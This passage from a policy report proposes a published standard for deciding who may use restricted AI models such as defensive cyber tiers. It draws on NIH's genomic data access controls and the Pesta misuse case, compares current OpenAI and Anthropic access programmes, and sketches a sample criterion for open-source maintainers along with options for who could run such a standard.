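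The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, controls access to genetic data from study participants. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, an applicant must be a permanent employee of an institution, at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. An institutional official co-signs the request, and a committee responsible for the dataset decides. Access lasts a year and is renewable. If the committee refuses, it gives the reason, and the researcher can change the project and resubmit.

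NIH posts approved researchers' names and projects online. Researchers must report any breach within 24 hours, and NIH can revoke their access at once if they break the terms. But it can reject a request "for any reason at NIH's discretion".

### What went wrong at NIH

In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor, asked NIH for data on children's brains, saying he wanted to study differences between men and women. A graduate student working with him had called that topic "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing intelligence between races, according to *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026). NIH approved the request. In September 2019, after Pesta and his collaborators had published a paper on race and intelligence, NIH ordered him to stop and opened an investigation. About a year later, while still investigating him, NIH approved his request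 for data from a second study.

Pesta denies misleading NIH. *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, a reply from the scientists who run the ABCD Study, says he misled the agency and shared the data with an unauthorised person. It disputes that Pesta himself published articles using the study's data.

NIH could confirm that Pesta was a professor, but it couldn't tell from his job what he planned to do. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China got data from the same study by faking an affiliation with an American university. A better identity check might have caught that researcher, but it wouldn't have stopped Pesta.

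Applicants for the second study's data now need training, an approved institution and a record free of misuse, according to ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026*. Requiring a clean record is sensible, but it can't screen out someone who will misuse data for the first time.

Tighter conditions also burden honest researchers. COGR, which represents research institutions, explains in *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that users must attest that their systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard. COGR asked NIH for more time. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist whose group lost access for two months because its servers didn't comply. He wanted only brain scans and questionnaires, but the rule covered everything in the study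 because some of the data was genetic.

### The parts of a standard

A published standard for access to AI models would need rules that prevent both these failures and those of the AI companies' own programmes, though each rule has a drawback.

| Part | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the models, users and uses it covers | A firm signs up for work that the contract turns out to ban | Updates with every new model |
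| Testable conditions | Reviewers give different answers to applicants with the same documents | Some suitable people just miss the threshold |
| Accepted evidence | An applicant leaves out the document that mattered | Forgers know what to forge |
| Alternatives for small applicants | A volunteer fails for lack of an employer | Reviewers have to judge more kinds of evidence |
| Named decision-maker | Nobody answers for a bad decision | The office attracts lobbying |
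| Time limit | Defenders wait while attackers catch up | More staff, or hasty decisions |
| Reasons for refusal | Honest applicants repeat the same mistake | Writing time, and care over reasons that expose detection methods |
| Appeal to someone else | A reviewer's error stands | More people see confidential files |
| Suspension rules | A user under investigation gets new access, or a provider cuts off a customer for unrelated reasons | An innocent user may have to wait |
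| Conflicts of interest | A provider turns away a competitor | Outside reviewers for some cases |
| Regular statistics | Nobody notices that small firms fail more often | Record-keeping, and small totals that may identify people |

The conditions are of little use to applicants if the provider can refuse anyone who meets them. Microsoft and NIH both keep that right, so applicants can use the conditions only to predict a refusal. Providers need some discretion, for example when they have linked an applicant's payment card to an earlier attack. A fairer rule would admit everyone who meets the conditions unless the reviewer records a specific risk. Anyone hearing an appeal could then see that record, even when the applicant can't.

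A time limit on reviewing applications needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. De Mooy wants a model to be released automatically if its review overruns. Approving customers the same way would be a bad rule, because an attacker could get in by applying when reviewers were busiest. Passing late applications to another reviewer would be safer.

The provider also needs enough reviewers. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that in April 2024 NIH started rejecting all new requests from "countries of concern", including China. NIH doubted the identities of some applicants, but it also said it couldn't manage reviewing more than 2,500 requests a year. A provider with a strict deadline and too few staff might also resort to blanket exclusions.

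None of the three systems' published rules describes an appeal to a separate body. A rejected NIH applicant can resubmit, but the committee for that dataset decides again. Handling appeals needn't require many staff. In the earlier worked example, 5,085 of 100,000 applicants were refused. If one in five of them appealed and each appeal took three hours to review, the reviews would take about 3,050 hours, roughly a year's work for two people.

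A provider that suspends a user immediately could still give a reason within five working days and a final decision within 30. The user should get no new access while the decision is pending, which would have blocked Pesta's second approval.

To deal with conflicts of interest, a provider could keep its sales staff out of decisions and send applications from competitors to an outside reviewer.

Statistics help only if the publisher explains what it is counting. According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, the agency had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or 0.09 per cent, by July 2018, when the published figures end. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that NIH confirmed 40 violations between 2018 and 2024. That makes 78 in total, yet McIntire counts at least 63 incidents since 2007. The definitions seem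 to differ, since NIH's figure includes researchers who published too early.

The numbers of requests are just as hard to reconcile. GAO reported about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and an approval rate of around 78 per cent, which would mean about 36,800 approvals in one year. But NIH told McIntire that it had approved just over 92,000 since 2007. One figure may count each dataset separately and the other each project.

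Even a well-defined violation rate counts only the violations somebody noticed. GAO warned that NIH may be missing violations that researchers don't report. If NIH had learned of only one in ten violations before July 2018, the true rate would have been 0.9 per cent. A provider should therefore publish how it looks for misuse and how many cases it found. It should also report applications, refusals by reason, median waiting times and appeal results, broken down by country and size of organisation.

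### How the current programmes compare

In the table below, "published" means an applicant can read a rule clear enough to use. "Partly published" means the rule leaves out something important. "Not found" means no such rule turned up in the public documents, though a company may have one internally.

| Part | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic Project Glasswing | US trusted partner list |
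|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date checked | 30 November 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | 2 June 2026 announcement | 30 October 2026 |
| Scope | Partly published | Published | Partly published | Partly published |
| Testable conditions | Partly published | Published | Not found | Not found |
| Accepted evidence | Partly published | Published | Not found | Not found |
| Alternatives for small applicants | Partly published | Published | Not found | Not found |
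| Named decision-maker | Partly published | Partly published | Partly published | Partly published |
| Time limit | Not found | Partly published | Not found | Not found |
| Reasons for refusal | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Appeal to someone else | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Suspension rules | Partly published | Partly published | Not found | Not found |
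| Conflicts of interest | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Regular statistics | Partly published | Not found | Partly published | Not found |

OpenAI gets "partly published" for scope because it lists the models in each tier but not the regions it excludes. Its suspension score is based on its contract terms as they stood on 9 August, which let it act at its "sole discretion". OpenAI and Glasswing get some credit for statistics because they publish participant totals, though neither publishes refusals.

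All four programmes identify the company or government involved in the decision, but not the office responsible. Anthropic's cyber programme has targets for deciding on its two lower tiers but none for the highest. Anthropic said in June that later rounds of Glasswing would give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software. That is promising, but a maintainer couldn't use it to apply. Anthropic's programme for biologists would also score poorly on conditions and evidence, because the company hasn't said what a laboratory must prove.

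The main gap in the published rules is in how they handle refusals. Anthropic's cyber programme publishes the most about how to qualify, but applicants it wrongly rejects have no published right to a reason or an outside review. They can reapply after seven days, which lets them supply a missing document but doesn't correct a reviewer's misreading.

### A sample criterion

The following criterion would give volunteer maintainers access to a defensive tier. A maintainer is someone with authority to approve changes to a piece of software. Its thresholds are only suggestions.

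1. An individual qualifies if they have been a maintainer of an open-source project for at least the past 12 months. At least 500 other public projects must depend on it, or a major Linux distribution must install it by default.
2. The project must have fixed and announced a security flaw in the past 24 months. If it had none to fix, maintainers of two projects that depend on it may instead confirm that the applicant handles problems responsibly.
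3. The provider accepts the project's public history and a public package index as evidence. To prove control of the project, the applicant publishes a one-time code there within 48 hours of receiving it.
4. The applicant doesn't need an employer, a company, a degree or a professional certificate. The provider checks their identity and lends them a hardware security key if they can't afford one.
5. The applicant may use the model to find, confirm and fix flaws in the project and the code it depends on, using only computers they control.
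6. The provider's access office decides within 10 working days. It approves anyone who meets conditions 1 to 4 and agrees to condition 5, unless it records a specific risk. An overdue application goes to another reviewer.
7. A refusal names the condition that the applicant failed, or states that the office recorded a risk. The applicant has 30 days to appeal to a reviewer outside the provider.
8. Access lasts a year and is renewable. The provider may suspend it immediately for suspected misuse but must give a reason within five working days.

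Suppose Ana, who has no employer, spends her spare time maintaining a library that reads image files. She has approved its changes for three years, 2,300 public projects depend on it, and she fixed and announced two flaws last year. She passes the identity check and posts the code the same evening. She meets the conditions and should have access within two weeks. NIH's employment rule would bar her from applying, and MAPP would turn her away because she doesn't sell a security product. OpenAI lets her apply for Daybreak Blue, but she can't tell how much the library's popularity would count.

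If only 300 public projects depended on the library, and no major distribution installed it, Ana would fail the first condition and the provider would give that as the reason for refusing her. That might be the wrong result, because a little-known library can control something important, such as the pumps at a water plant. A provider could add an alternative condition for software that critical infrastructure uses, and accept the operator's confirmation as evidence.

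A patient attacker could meet this criterion. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux distributions, for more than two years before hiding a back door in it. An engineer discovered the back door in March 2024. Jia Tan had become a maintainer and could have posted the one-time code. But an attacker who already controls widely used software can do enormous damage without an AI model, so access might add fairly little. The provider would also have to keep monitoring what maintainers do, especially because the permitted use doesn't include attacking other people's systems.

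### Who could run the standard

If each provider ran its own standard, as Microsoft does with MAPP, it could adapt the conditions quickly to its own models. But it would also judge complaints about its own decisions, and a small firm that wanted access to models from three providers would have to prove the same things three times.

An industry body could set common conditions. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers share definitions of access levels, use common security controls and put time limits on access. These recommendations are for outside testers of AI models, whose access may go deeper than a customer's, but shared definitions would also help customers, who currently have to compare Daybreak Red with Red Team Access themselves.

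Sharing the decisions as well would have larger effects. Take the error rates from the earlier example, in which a check misses 10 per cent of attackers and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of legitimate applicants. Suppose everyone applies to three providers, whose mistakes are unrelated:

| | Three separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into at least one programme | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent | 10 per cent |
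| Legitimate applicant gets into none | 0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent | 5 per cent |

A single shared check makes things harder for attackers, but it raises a legitimate applicant's chance of being shut out everywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 20. The real difference would be smaller, because providers often ask for similar documents and would make some of the same mistakes. Even so, an appeal matters much more when one refusal applies everywhere. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers could also face antitrust claims, so an industry body would do better to publish conditions and let each provider decide.

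An accredited third party could check an applicant's evidence once and give the result to every provider the applicant chooses. Anthropic already does something similar when it accepts a CREST accreditation from a testing firm. A shared check would save small firms money, as long as the fee was low. But a checker paid by applicants has a reason to approve them, so another organisation would have to audit a sample of its decisions.

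A regulator could give applicants rights enforceable in court. It could also change the rules in public, as NIH did in December 2025 when it published a proposal to revise its genomic data policy, with the stated aims of removing duplicate requirements and improving how the policy worked (NIH, 2025). But NIH's broad discretion shows that public control doesn't guarantee predictable decisions. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was worse for predictability than anything the companies had published. A regulator would need to follow the same rules on reasons, appeals and conflicts of interest.

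The most practical arrangement is probably for an industry body to draft the common conditions with defenders and outside experts, and for accredited checkers to verify the evidence. Each provider would still decide who uses its models and could suspend people in an emergency, but an independent panel would hear appeals. The panel could decide whether Ana maintains her library without knowing how the provider detects attacks.

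### Bills and proposals in 2026

De Mooy describes two bills in Congress on related problems. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Neither description includes a duty to publish who qualifies to use a restricted model. An audit could check whether a provider follows its own access rules, but a rejected applicant would still need to know what the rules were.

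De Mooy comes closer, asking the government for its access criteria as one of five questions. De Mooy would also hold officials accountable for failing to publish the promised reports by requiring them to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of waivers and extensions. If they kept missing reports, the programme would expire or need Congress to renew it. This penalty suits a government programme, which Congress can end, but applying the standard to private providers would require a different one, such as fines or a condition in government contracts.
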